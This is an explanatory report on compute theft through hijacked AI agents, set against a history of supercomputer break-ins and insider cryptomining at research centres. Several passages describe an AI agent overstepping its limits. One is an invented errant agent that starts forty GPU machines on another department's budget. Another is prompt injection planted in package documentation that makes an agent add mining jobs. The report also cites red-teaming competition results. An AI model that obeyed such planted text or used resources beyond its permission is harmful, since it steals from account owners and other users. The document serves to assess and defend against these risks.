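# Compute theft through hijacked AI agents and the record of supercomputer intrusions

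## What compute theft is and how large computers are shared

Compute theft is the unauthorized use of someone else's processors, or of access to an AI model that someone else pays for. People have stolen computing time from university supercomputers, company servers and rented cloud accounts, most often to mine cryptocurrency. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools, create another way to steal compute, because an outsider who hijacks an agent can use whatever computers it can reach. People who run, fund, audit or regulate large computers need to estimate how much compute an outsider could divert this way and judge whether anyone would notice.

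The simplest measure of a theft is processor time. A core-hour is one hour's use of a processor core, and a GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the chip that most AI runs on. A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, so AI researchers also count individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, called FLOP. Some AI laws use the total FLOP used to train a model to decide which developers have extra duties. Total FLOP equals chips × hours × 3,600 seconds × the operations per second each chip actually achieves. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in one GPU-hour, and a thousand such chips running for thirty days perform about 10²⁴.

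### How a research cluster works

A university supercomputer, or cluster, consists of many separate computers, called nodes, connected by a very fast network. *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024), a presentation from the US standards institute, divides such a system into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. Users log in to a few login nodes, where they edit files, compile programs and prepare their work. The heavy calculation runs on a much larger pool of compute nodes. To use those, a user requests a job, which NCSA's *Access the Compute Nodes*, a guide from a supercomputing centre in Illinois, describes as a temporary group of resources charged to an account. A program called the scheduler, very often Slurm, queues the jobs, starts them and records who used which resources.

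A computing centre usually grants each project an allocation, a fixed amount of computing for a fixed period, which the research group shares. At Paderborn in Germany, according to PC2's *Getting Started*, every user belongs to a project with an allocation, and the centre subtracts all use from it. Where a centre enforces the allocation strictly, it also limits how much computing anyone can take through that project, although most of the allocation is still available early in the period, when the group has used little.

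Clusters vary enormously in size, which determines how visible a given theft is. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) lists the British machines of 2020 by tier. The last column below shows the number of cores multiplied by 24 hours.

| Tier | Example | Cores | Cost (£ million) | Core-hours in a full day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: about 40 university machines | Balena, Bath | 3,000 | 1.2 | 72,000 |
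| 2: about 6 regional machines | Isambard, Met Office | 12,000 | 5 | 288,000 |
| 1: one national machine | ARCHER, Edinburgh | 120,000 | 43 | 2,880,000 |

Balena had 400 users, half of them students, and seven or eight cores for each user if everyone computed around the clock. A thief who took 300 cores would hold a tenth of the machine, and other users would probably wait longer in the queue. The same 300 cores would be 0.25 per cent of ARCHER and 0.04 per cent of its successor, ARCHER2, which has 750,000 cores.

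Davenport notes that users start at Tier 3 and work up, and that the heaviest users and their research students hold accounts on as many machines as they can get. They move between machines using credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program act under an account. The usual credential on a cluster is a pair of matching keys. The user keeps the private key and puts a copy of the public key on every machine that should let them in. An administrator can see the public key but cannot find out which computer holds the private key or whether a passphrase protects it. A researcher with accounts on all three machines in the table can reach 135,000 cores, though how much they can use depends on three separate allocations. The intruders who moved between European centres in May 2020 probably did so through users with accounts at more than one centre.

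### How a cloud account differs

A cloud customer rents machines and pays afterwards, rather than using up a grant. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges for on-demand virtual machines by the second, with a one-minute minimum, according to its *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. The main built-in limit is a quota on how many processors an account may run at one time. AWS counts virtual processors and sets a separate quota for each type of machine in each geographical region. It refuses any request that would exceed the quota, but the customer can then apply for a higher one.

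Starting quotas are low. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a new account can run five virtual processors in the standard instance families and none in the families with GPUs. But AWS raises quotas automatically as an account's use grows. An attacker who wants GPUs therefore has more to gain from the account of a company that already trains models than from a new account.

A quota limits the rate of use but not the total. This is its main difference from an allocation, which runs down to zero. An account with a quota of 256 virtual processors can use 184,320 processor-hours by running them all for thirty days, and three times as many in ninety days. If the account has quotas in several regions, it can use the sum of them.

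The total keeps growing until the customer notices the bill, if they ever do, and billing data arrives late. AWS refreshes the data behind its budget tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. It warns customers that costs may pass the alert threshold before the alert arrives and keep rising afterwards. A hundred stolen GPUs running through one 12-hour gap would provide 1,200 GPU-hours. Customers can set a budget to trigger an action, such as barring the account from starting more machines, but they have to set this up themselves.

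Google's arrangements are similar. An ordinary budget, as described in Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*, tracks costs and sends emails, and customers can also program a response. Google now offers optional hard spending caps as well. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services that the caps cover, including access to the Gemini models but not virtual machine rental. A cap takes effect with some delay, and the customer owes whatever accrues in the meantime. Actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer.

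### Why thieves mine cryptocurrency

Cryptomining, the most common known use of stolen compute, means running calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with coins. Thieves can profit from mining on general-purpose machines that would lose money for an honest miner, because the victim has already bought the hardware and pays for the electricity. For example, if a server earns one dollar's worth of coins a day and uses three dollars' worth of electricity, its owner would lose two dollars a day by mining, while a thief would keep the whole dollar.

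Mined coins are also easy to sell. A thief can exchange them the same day without finding a buyer for a particular piece of work, and thieves favour currencies such as Monero that hide the history of each transaction. Interruptions do little harm, since a miner shut down after six hours has still earned six hours of coins. By contrast, someone who wants to train an AI model on stolen machines needs data, expertise and a long run on many chips that work together, and then has to get the finished model out. A closer rival to mining is LLMjacking, in which the thief uses a stolen key or an exposed server to run queries on a language model at someone else's expense. People will also buy this access ready-made.

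### AI agents and the access they need

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. The tools matter most here because a chatbot that only answers questions cannot divert computing time.

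On a cluster, an agent is useful because it does what its user would otherwise type. NERSC, a large US research computing centre, recommends agents for drafting job scripts, explaining why a job failed and tidying analysis code. To do this, an agent has to read the user's files and logs and run commands, and at NERSC it has the same permissions as the user. According to the *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, researchers already use coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex there for programming help and for managing jobs, and every command runs under the user's personal account.

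The agent can run outside the cluster. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* distinguishes agents that run entirely on the user's own computer from those that run on the login node over a remote connection. LUMI forbids users from giving their credentials to an agent on a third party's system, but allows an agent on a workstation where the user stores keys. If those keys also give access to machines at other centres, the agent may be able to reach those machines too.

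Computing centres differ in how much they allow AI agents to do. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy permits an agent to execute commands that the user has explicitly reviewed and prohibits it from submitting jobs on its own. LUMI asks users to watch their agents and avoid running more than one. A written prohibition binds the user, but it stops a hijacked agent only if the cluster can tell the agent's submissions from the user's, which is hard when both come from the same account.

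To train a model or keep a service running in the cloud, an agent needs a credential that lets it start and stop machines. Unless the person who grants this access limits it, the agent can use the account's whole quota.

### Three cases that news reports mix up

"AI agent steals computing power" could describe three different events: an attacker hijacks an agent, a model that nobody has compromised misbehaves, or someone uses an agent to carry out a cyberattack. CAISI makes much the same distinctions in its notice, asking about the first two and leaving out the third.

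An AI agent is hijacked when an outsider diverts it from its owner's purposes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the usual method as placing instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page. This works because current agents receive their developer's instructions and outside data as a single input, without firmly separating the two. In an invented example, a chemist asks an agent to install a simulation package and submit a week of jobs. A stranger has hidden instructions in the package's documentation, which cause the agent to add a mining program to each job. The chemist gets correct results and notices only that the jobs are slow.

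CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, though the number of successes differed sharply between models. The contest did not measure how often such attacks would succeed on real clusters, where an attacker may get few tries and cannot see how the agent responds.

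An attacker-run agent is one that the thief controls from the start. For example, a criminal might buy a list of stolen cloud passwords and set an agent to find out which still work and to start machines on those accounts. Nobody has tampered with this agent, and the victim may not use AI at all.

An errant agent misuses computing resources without any outsider telling it to. For example, a company might ask an agent to improve a sales forecast by Friday, and the agent might start forty GPU machines on another department's budget and leave them running over the weekend. The agent may have pursued its goal too literally or simply made a mistake; LUMI warns of agents that submit jobs or fall into runaway loops. This counts as compute theft in the sense that the agent used the machines without permission.

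Some cases are borderline. If a supplier plants a hidden trigger in a model and later uses it, the agent is hijacked, because it is serving an outsider's purpose. Copying an agent's access key and using it directly is ordinary credential theft, because the agent plays no part.

### Why a hijacked agent resembles an insider

An outside intruder has to obtain a credential and log in, and often tries to gain wider access rights. Defenders have long experience of watching for these steps. A hijacked agent is much more like a dishonest employee, because it is already inside, under a valid account, with a standing reason to run jobs.

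The US cybersecurity agency CISA's definition of an insider threat, in *Defining Insider Threats*, covers harm that someone does through authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly". By this definition, the owner of a hijacked agent is an unwitting insider. CISA has since added material on AI to its insider threat guide, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

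*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an invented case in which an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, and through it alters contracts and approves payments. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. Because the actions run under the agent's real identity, they look legitimate in the logs and take longer to detect. An attacker could use an agent on a cluster in much the same way to run compute jobs.

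The comparison with a dishonest employee holds only partly. The employee knows about the theft and may fear being caught, while the owner of a hijacked agent is unaware of it and will honestly deny it. The owner is still responsible under Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, the rules of an American university's computing centre, which treat an agent's actions exactly as if the user had typed the commands. The rules also warn that an agent can issue commands faster than its user can read them, which makes close supervision a weak safeguard.

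The comparison with insiders gives a starting point for estimating how much an outsider could take. As long as the agent gains no rights beyond its owner's, it can divert at most what the owner could have used, which is the remaining allocation on each cluster within reach or the cloud quota multiplied by the time until someone intervenes. Using the owner's rights also affects the chance of discovery. Jobs that go through the scheduler leave an entry and a charge, and rented machines appear on a bill, so the stolen hours are often on record from the first day, but under the name of someone entitled to use the machine.

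## Break-ins at research supercomputers

Intruders at research supercomputers have usually logged in through real users' accounts, as a hijacked agent would. Leif Nixon, a security officer at Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre, also led incident response for EGI, a federation of more than 300 computing sites. In *Our Current Threat Environment* (2013), he attributed 90 per cent of incidents in that community to stolen or weak credentials. Because researchers have accounts at several centres, a password stolen at one often works at another. In several of the best-documented cases, the intruders then gained administrator rights on the machines they had reached, which a hijacked agent doesn't need.

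### The Stakkato intrusions, 2003 to 2005

The Stakkato intrusions ran from 2003 to 2005. Nixon counts more than 1,000 compromised sites over 18 months, including supercomputers, universities, companies and military systems, and estimates the damage in the millions.

In spring 2004 the intrusions reached TeraGrid, a network of American supercomputing sites funded by the National Science Foundation. Krebs (2004) reported in *Hackers Strike Advanced Computing Networks* that the intruders had targeted as many as 20 institutions. Some researchers could not use TeraGrid for up to five days while staff assessed the damage. The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado suspended access to its supercomputers and did not expect to restore it until the following week. Stanford, which was outside TeraGrid, quarantined at least 30 computers.

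Accounts differ on how far the intruder got into TeraGrid. Krebs reported break-ins to its systems in Illinois and San Diego. In *Hackers breach supercomputer centers* (Roberts, 2004), an official at the foundation said that hackers had reached other systems at the partner sites but none that made up TeraGrid. Roberts also reports that Stanford found out when users noticed that the last login time displayed by the system did not match their memory.

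The fullest account is *tempting fate* (Singer, 2005), by Abe Singer, a security researcher at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. One morning in late March, Singer received an automatic email about an administrator's failed attempt to run a privileged command on the machine that managed all the others. A phone call confirmed that the administrator had made no such attempt. The logs led to a user who had logged in from a partner institution. Singer called the institution, and within a couple of hours its staff confirmed that they had an intruder too.

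The San Diego intruder gained full control of eight machines out of several hundred. Staff could reinstall each one in under two hours, but the intruder kept coming back. After a newspaper quoted the centre's spokesperson as saying the intruder had not reached its core infrastructure, the intruder took over the login node of a supercomputer, sent all its users a message quoting the article, and shut the node down. The centre left that system off, because it was due to be retired in a few weeks, and changed several thousand passwords. Later the intruder deleted some users' files, and the centre disconnected itself from the internet until staff had fixed the fault. The centre's first public statement, SDSC (2004), was issued on 8 April, well before the incident ended, and described four days of access, quick detection and no major interruption to service.

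Sweden's own national centre had repeated intrusions that June. After one on the 22nd, it disconnected from all other networks while staff examined every machine. This also left it unable to tell its users what was happening until two days later, when Nixon (2004) wrote to them in *Yet another intrusion*. The intruder had used a brand-new password, "stolen, again". Five days after that message, *System status* (Nixon, 2004) reported that a cluster called Monolith would stay down for at least the rest of the week, and that users of another machine were waiting for new passwords by post for the second time. Nixon doesn't name the intruder in either message, though the method was the same as in San Diego.

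The intruder's motive is less clear. Laboratory staff said at the time that the attackers cared more about computing power than sabotage, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Universities, research centers retrench after hacks* (2004). But Pete Beckman of Argonne National Laboratory told Krebs that the attackers seemed to have done little more than see how much access they could get. Singer does record one clear instance of compute theft. Another university found the intruder's password-guessing program running on its cluster, working on what appeared to be a fragment of San Diego's password file.

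Staff at TeraGrid's Illinois site traced the intruder by hand through computers in the United States, France and Croatia to a 16-year-old in Sweden, as McLaughlin recounts for Fordham University. The teenager had posted screenshots online that showed him using a machine he had no right to use. A Swedish court convicted him of six intrusions. Nixon reports that he received a suspended sentence because of his age and was ordered to pay damages in the low tens of thousands of euros. In 2009 American prosecutors charged a 21-year-old Swede with intrusions at NASA's supercomputing division and the theft of source code from the network equipment maker Cisco, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets*. Sweden agreed to take over that prosecution the following year, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California,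 announced in *Kingdom of Sweden Accepts Request for Transfer of Prosecution* (2010).

### Bitcoin mining on academic clusters in 2011

Outsiders were mining bitcoin on research clusters by the summer of 2011. *Compromised clusters used for bitcoin mining* (Nixon, 2011), a message sent to other security staff on 2 August, reported intrusions at multiple sites in at least two countries, some on clusters "of significant size". Nixon thought the intrusions followed a well-known pattern but that the mining was new. The message gives no figures for hours used or coins earned.

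The same summer, an intruder broke into Titan, a cluster at the University of Oslo. Staff found that someone had replaced a login program with one that also recorded passwords. The intruder controlled at least three machines, including the one that managed the cluster. According to file dates, the first tampering occurred on 23 June and the takeover of the third machine on 15 July. Nixon, who investigated, traced the intrusion to the account of a user at a European astrophysics facility, where the intruder already controlled many machines. He then traced it to three or four large astrophysics sites around the world before losing the trail. Nixon's account of Titan mentions stolen passwords but not mining.

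A further series of break-ins at the end of that year involved Poland, Norway, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and ended with the arrest of another 16-year-old, who was Dutch. Nixon told colleagues in 2013 that their main threat was "a sixteen-year-old kid using tactics from the previous decade".

### The European shutdowns of May 2020

The next big wave of break-ins forced much larger machines offline, and for longer. It became public on Monday 11 May 2020, when Edinburgh took ARCHER, the British national supercomputer, offline. The intrusions had begun earlier in Germany. Operators of NEMO, a cluster in Freiburg, said the attacks there might date from 9 January, according to DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked*.

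On the same Monday, bwHPC, which coordinates research computing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, announced that five clusters were unavailable. The Cyber Post lists them as two in Karlsruhe, one in Tübingen, the chemistry cluster JUSTUS, and Hawk in Stuttgart, which had opened that February. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported that later in the week Jülich shut down three systems, including the 120,000-core JUWELS, and Dresden shut down Taurus. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* cited a German journalist who had counted at least nine German supercomputers attacked, six of which were offline at the time.

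| Centre | Machines | Access closed | Access restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | ARCHER (120,000 cores) | 11 May | 21 May |
| Bath | Balena (3,000 cores) | 13 May | 22 May |
| Leibniz, near Munich | All, including SuperMUC (300,000 cores) | 14 May | After 4 June, daytime only |
| CSCS, Switzerland | All | 14 May | By 27 May |
| Karlsruhe | bwUniCluster 2.0, ForHLR II | Mid-May | Mid-June, with restrictions until August |
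| Dresden, Stuttgart | Taurus, Hawk | Mid-May | Still closed in late May |

*ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020), the operator's official report to ARCHER's funders, credits the discovery of the break-in to the machine's manufacturer, Cray/HPE, which recognised traces of an attack that another site had warned it about. Edinburgh said the intruders had misused "a small number of user accounts", a phrase CyberScoop repeats. Before reopening, staff replaced every user's password and keys, changed the administrators' credentials, restored local file systems to their pre-attack state and scanned the rest. They also began requiring both a key and a password at each login. Routine requests to the helpdesk's self-service system rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, because every user had to set up access again.

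The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) noticed malicious activity on its systems and closed outside access, according to a notice of 16 May (CSCS, 2020). The national weather forecasts, which run on its machines, continued. Users had access again by 27 May, according to a second notice (CSCS, 2020).

The Leibniz centre, LRZ, announced on 14 May that it had closed its machines to the outside world (LMU, *NOTE*, 2020). Its director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, explained in LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) that jobs were still running on 1 June but users could not collect the results, and that Bavarian prosecutors and police were investigating with the help of five LRZ staff. Once access resumed, it would be limited to 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. so that staff could watch it closely, according to the centre's newsletter of 4 June (LRZ, 2020). Dresden and Stuttgart had set no date for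 reopening when Duo, a security company, reviewed the incidents in late May.

Some of the stalled projects were studying the new coronavirus. RWTH Aachen's *CLAIX-2018 contributes to the Sars-CoV-2 research* (2020) reports that the centres closed so abruptly that researchers could not first save their data and results. It also describes how Aachen's machine was brought in to help.

Isambard, a regional British machine, went offline as a precaution although its staff had found no evidence of access, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). It kept running queued jobs until staff cleared the remaining ones and began updating the software. The same notes record a disagreement over two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a one-time code. One view was that it was overkill and would get in the way of research. The other was that it would stop an attacker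 on one machine from simply logging in to the next, and that American centres already used it widely.

Karlsruhe's two clusters came back online in mid-June without key-based login, which broke the automated workflows that many scientists relied on. By August, KIT (2020) reports, the centre had introduced one-time codes and allowed keys again. An automated workflow can use a key without a code only if the key is limited to a single command and staff have approved it. An AI agent with such a key could do much less harm than one with its owner's ordinary login.

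### Nine days at Bath

The University of Bath's cluster, Balena, was one of the smaller systems affected, but its response is the best documented. James Davenport, the university's academic lead for high-performance computing, ran the response and described it in the 2026 talk that lists the British machines by tier. At the time, no IT staff were on campus because of the pandemic, Balena's manager was on paternity leave, and the university had no plan for a security incident on the cluster. The university's first online exams were due to start the following Monday. Staff and students also used a single password for most university services, so a password stolen on Balena might also give access to that person's email.

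The first warning arrived at 23.23 on Monday 11 May, when the absent manager forwarded an email to Balena's administrator. Its subject was "Issues with ARCHER and (potentially) Cirrus", which Davenport calls a weak subject line. It named two Edinburgh machines but did not indicate that Bath might be attacked next. Fourteen hours later, three members of staff set up a shared discussion and asked Davenport to take charge.

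By 16.16 on Tuesday the university's security manager had found an account with onward access to Balena and notified the incident response team for British higher education. At 18.04 the administrator reported no sign that an intruder had gained full control, but recommended stopping outgoing access. Davenport authorised a temporary stop at 18.07, which protected other centres before Bath knew how badly it was affected. By 23.01 the team knew that intruders had used both Balena and a general Linux service, which the security manager believed was still safe.

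On Wednesday morning Davenport found that the mail system was marking all the team's emails about the incident as spam. At 14.40 that day the administrator concluded that the intruders had compromised Balena. The security manager agreed at 15.07, and at 15.27 the administrator told users that the machine was offline.

Deciding who had to change their passwords was harder. Standard practice was to make everyone at the university do so, which meant 25,000 people in the last days before online examinations. Davenport restricted the change to people who had used Balena while it was under attack, which the team put at 3 to 15 May. There were at most 400 of them, and the students among them had few or no examinations in the first week. The service desk opened on Friday night and Saturday to help them. The risk was that the intruders had collected other people's passwords through the general Linux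 service. The team had no evidence of password collection on either system, but Davenport notes that it is hard to rule out. He also concedes that the team should have been clearer about which users it meant.

Getting Balena running again took most of the nine days. It ran an old version of its operating system, and the company that had assembled the machine had gone into liquidation. Bath updated the software only about once a year, because jobs could last a week and clearing all jobs for maintenance could take even longer. The administrator tried to rebuild the machine on a newer version but had problems with the file system, which came from a different supplier. On 20 May the team settled for updating the old version. Nobody could tell them how the intruders had gained administrator rights, so they had no guarantee that either version was safe. Balena reopened at 15.19 on Friday 22 May.

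Davenport thinks the improvised team worked very well and kept the cluster's users properly informed. Communication with senior management was poor. The pro-vice-chancellor for research, who was responsible for the work done on Balena, heard about the attack through a rumour and asked for an update on 19 May, a week after the attack began. The chief executive was "pretty angry".

Communication between centres was worse, and probably mattered more. The warning to ARCHER went from Jülich to Cray in Germany, then to Cray in Britain, and then to Edinburgh. It took this route because the centres had bought machines from the same company, and a centre with a different supplier would not have received it this way. Within Britain, the technical group for the regional machines did not share what it knew outside the group. Bath heard on the first night because its manager happened to belong to that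 group through Isambard, and Davenport says that universities without such a connection were much worse off. A message from the National Cyber Security Centre reached the wider community on Friday evening, two days after Balena had gone offline.

### The dispute over motive

EGI's security team reported mining in an analysis of two incidents published on Friday 15 May. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker in both incidents was targeting academic data centres to mine cryptocurrency with their processors, and the team thought the two were potentially related. The currency was Monero, according to Computing. The next day, ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* reported mining malware on multiple machines and called it the first time that outside hackers, rather than employees, had done this to a supercomputer. Nixon's 2011 message shows that it was not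 the first time. EGI's statement of 20 May was narrower than ZDNet's headline. It said that mining software had affected the targets "in some instances" and that EGI had no evidence of an attack on its own federation's data centres (EGI, 2020).

Several of the victims rejected the mining explanation or would not endorse it. A University of Edinburgh spokesman said that reports linking the ARCHER incident to mining were "incorrect", according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). The Swiss centre said that the background to the attack was unclear, a statement SecurityWeek printed next to EGI's claim. Kranzlmüller called mining an unproven hypothesis and argued that LRZ would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption at once. This would rule out heavy mining on idle processors. It is weaker evidence against mining on a busy machine, where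 a thief's job may replace a researcher's and draw similar power.

Another theory was that the attackers wanted to steal coronavirus research or slow it down. An anonymous employee at one of the centres suggested this to ThePrint because several laboratories had found intruders only on their login nodes, not on the machines that do the calculations. Kranzlmüller doubted it because the first intrusions took place at the start of the year, when LRZ had no major coronavirus projects. The data would also be hard for outsiders to use, and the scientists would publish the results anyway. Still, the presence of intruders only on login nodes also counts against mining as the main purpose, since most of a cluster's processors are elsewhere. An intruder with a valid account could have submitted mining jobs to those processors, but the scheduler would have recorded the jobs.

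Davenport and others at Bath suspected that the mining was a cover for something else, but his evidence for this is thin. On 19 May 2020 he told the pro-vice-chancellor that the intruders had done preparatory work on Balena and that there was no evidence either way about whether they had taken anything. That preparation would fit either espionage or mining that had not yet started. In June 2026 he said that people without access to classified information still did not know what the hack was.

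These statements are compatible. Intruders probably mined cryptocurrency at a few sites, but no public evidence shows that they did so at ARCHER, Leibniz or Bath. Investigators have not published proof that one group was behind all the incidents. At the time, Duo also found signs of mining in some cases and none in others. The evidence does not establish that the May 2020 intrusions were a mass theft of supercomputer time.

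### Kobalos and the closures of 2026

In February 2021 the Slovak security company ESET described Kobalos, a small and unusually sophisticated piece of malware found on research clusters. *Kobalos, a complex Linux malware targets high-performance computing clusters* (Paganini, 2021) reports that signs of it went back to late 2019 and that its operators remained active after that. ESET worked on the case with the computer security team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The other victims included a large Asian internet provider and a North American security firm.

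DatacenterDynamics reported that ESET described the number of victims as very limited and gave the size of only one affected supercomputer, which had 512 gigabytes of memory and almost a petabyte of storage. ESET could not explain why so many of the victims were research computers, which are typically harder to get into than other academic servers. Kobalos was in use during the shutdowns of May 2020, but the overlap in dates does not by itself show that the two were connected.

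Two closures in spring 2026 appear to have been responses to software vulnerabilities rather than break-ins. On 30 April Heidelberg University disabled the login nodes of its Helix cluster and had resolved the problem by 16.36 that day. Its announcement mentions a "serious security breach", but the title, *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability* (Heidelberg University), points to a software flaw. On 15 May LRZ blocked access to its AI systems because of newly published weaknesses in the operating system. *Unscheduled Maintenance, 19 May 2026* (LRZ, 2026) records an outage of 98 hours. The centre terminated all running jobs, and users had to resubmit them. LRZ found no sign in its logs that the publicly known attacks could have reached the system.

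### No count of stolen core-hours

None of the centres' own accounts gives a number of stolen core-hours. Simpson and colleagues publish ARCHER's monthly utilisation but attribute none of it to the intruders. It was 83 per cent in April 2020, 80 in May and 82 in June. If ARCHER had stood idle for ten days in May and those days had been counted, that month's figure could not have exceeded 68 per cent. Either jobs kept running while users were locked out, as they did at Leibniz, or the calculation leaves out the closure. In both cases, any hours the intruders used would be mixed in with everyone else's.

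For Balena, at least, we can calculate an upper limit on the theft. The machine could supply 72,000 core-hours a day, or about 766,000 from the start of 3 May, when the period of attack began, until it went offline. The nine-day closure deprived users of up to 648,000 core-hours. To take that much, the intruders would have needed about 85 per cent of the machine for ten and a half days, which its 400 users would almost certainly have noticed. They might well have missed a theft of 5 per cent over the same period, which would come to about 38,000 core-hours, or roughly half a day of Balena's output.

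## Staff and users who mined on machines they were allowed to use

Some thieves were researchers, engineers and contractors who mined cryptocurrency on machines they were allowed to use for work. The intruders of 2004 and 2020, by contrast, had to take over someone's account before they could use a supercomputer. The insiders' cases are the closest human parallel to a hijacked agent, because they involved valid accounts used for the wrong purpose. The new passwords and one-time codes that centres introduced after 2020 would have done little to stop these users.

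Misuse by an account's owner looks much like misuse by a stranger. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, point out that when a user suddenly runs completely different programs on the same allocation, either the user has departed from the allocation's purpose or someone may have stolen the user's credentials. A hijacked agent could cause the same change in programs.

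### The NSF researcher

In the best-documented case, a researcher mined bitcoin at two supercomputing centres funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF Office of Inspector General (2014) valued the computing at more than $150,000 and the bitcoin at $8,000 to $10,000.

Staff at one centre noticed odd activity in the researcher's account on a weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), they cut the connection and considered whether an outsider had taken over the account. When they contacted the researcher, he said he had started the processes himself for his research. The centre later established that the processes were mining bitcoin.

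The centre that first noticed the mining alerted the other NSF centres, and one of them then found mining under the same researcher's account. His home institution, which had also been warned, checked its own machines and found that he had mined another currency, Litecoin, there. Both NSF centres froze his account and those of his whole research group. None of the inspector general's reports records how long the mining lasted.

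The owner of a hijacked agent could unintentionally mislead a centre in the same way by assuming that an unfamiliar job was one of the dozens the agent submits each day.

Neither centre allowed any user to mine, but investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorized access to justify a prosecution. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report* (2014) says evidence of criminal intent was lacking. It recommended recovering the costs and debarring the researcher (banning him from federal funding) for three years. NSF proposed a five-year debarment but eventually negotiated a voluntary exclusion of 18 months with 100 hours of community service, according to the *OIG Semiannual Report* (2016).

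### Harvard and Sarov

In February 2014 Harvard stopped someone from mining dogecoin, a currency similar to bitcoin, on its Odyssey cluster. Odyssey had 14,000 cores, according to insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014). The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes an internal email from James Cuff, the assistant dean for research computing. Cuff wrote that the operation was "consuming significant resources" to take part in a mining contest and that the person responsible had permanently lost access to all research computing facilities.

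Cuff would not comment further, so the duration of the mining, its cost and how it was discovered are not public. A postdoctoral researcher who invested in dogecoin told the newspaper that many days of mining on Odyssey might have earned hundreds of dollars, perhaps thousands, but this was a guess, and the researcher had no part in the investigation.

The engineers at Sarov, a closed Russian city where the Soviet Union built its first nuclear weapon, connected their supercomputer, which normally stayed offline for security, to the internet. The nuclear centre then caught them and handed them to the Federal Security Service, according to Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018).

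Bitcoin mining at a secret Russian nuclear lab between May and September 2017, mostly at night on unused computers, caused $17,700 of damage, according to court materials cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). The court sent one engineer to a penal colony for three years and three months and gave a second a suspended sentence of four years. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) reported that the court fined a third engineer 450,000 roubles, about $7,000, for attempting to mine.

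The NSF researcher had used more than eight times as much computing by value and never faced prosecution. The difference in treatment probably reflects the site's secrecy and how the engineers broke its rules. The court convicted the jailed engineer of illegally accessing computer information, spreading a harmful program and violating the rules for operating computers.

### CSIRO and Digital River

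CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor in January 2018 for data archiving and software support. The job gave him access to the agency's servers and supercomputers. He mined Ethereum and Monero on two of the supercomputers for just over a month and made A$9,422, according to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*.

CSIRO noticed something seriously impairing its systems and called the police, who searched the contractor's home that March. He confessed almost immediately. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) lists the work that lost computing time, including medical research, climate modelling and analysis of pulsar signals. CSIRO put the cost at A$76,668.

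The contractor pleaded guilty to modifying data without authorization to cause impairment, an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. In September 2020 the court sentenced him to 15 months, which he could serve in the community, with 300 hours of community service. The magistrate accepted that he had done no permanent damage but called his conduct on such a complex system reckless.

A later case, at the American e-commerce company Digital River, falls just outside this category because the thief had resigned in February 2020. Between December 2020 and May 2021, he used the company's AWS account to mine Ethereum, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). The company paid more than $45,000 for the AWS machines, and he sold the coins for more than $7,000.

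Prosecutors did not explain how he could still get into the account ten months after leaving, or how he was caught. He received three years' probation and an order to repay more than $45,000, according to MEXC's *Cryptojacking Scandal* (2025), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. Like his access, an agent's credentials could keep working after its task ends if nobody withdraws them.

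### What the mining cost and what it earned

In the three cases with figures for both sides, the victim's cost was between 6 and 19 times the thief's gain.

| Case | How long it ran | Victim's cost | Thief's gain | Cost ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF centres | Not published | Over $150,000 | $8,000–10,000 | 15–19 |
| CSIRO | Just over a month | A$76,668 | A$9,422 | 8.1 |
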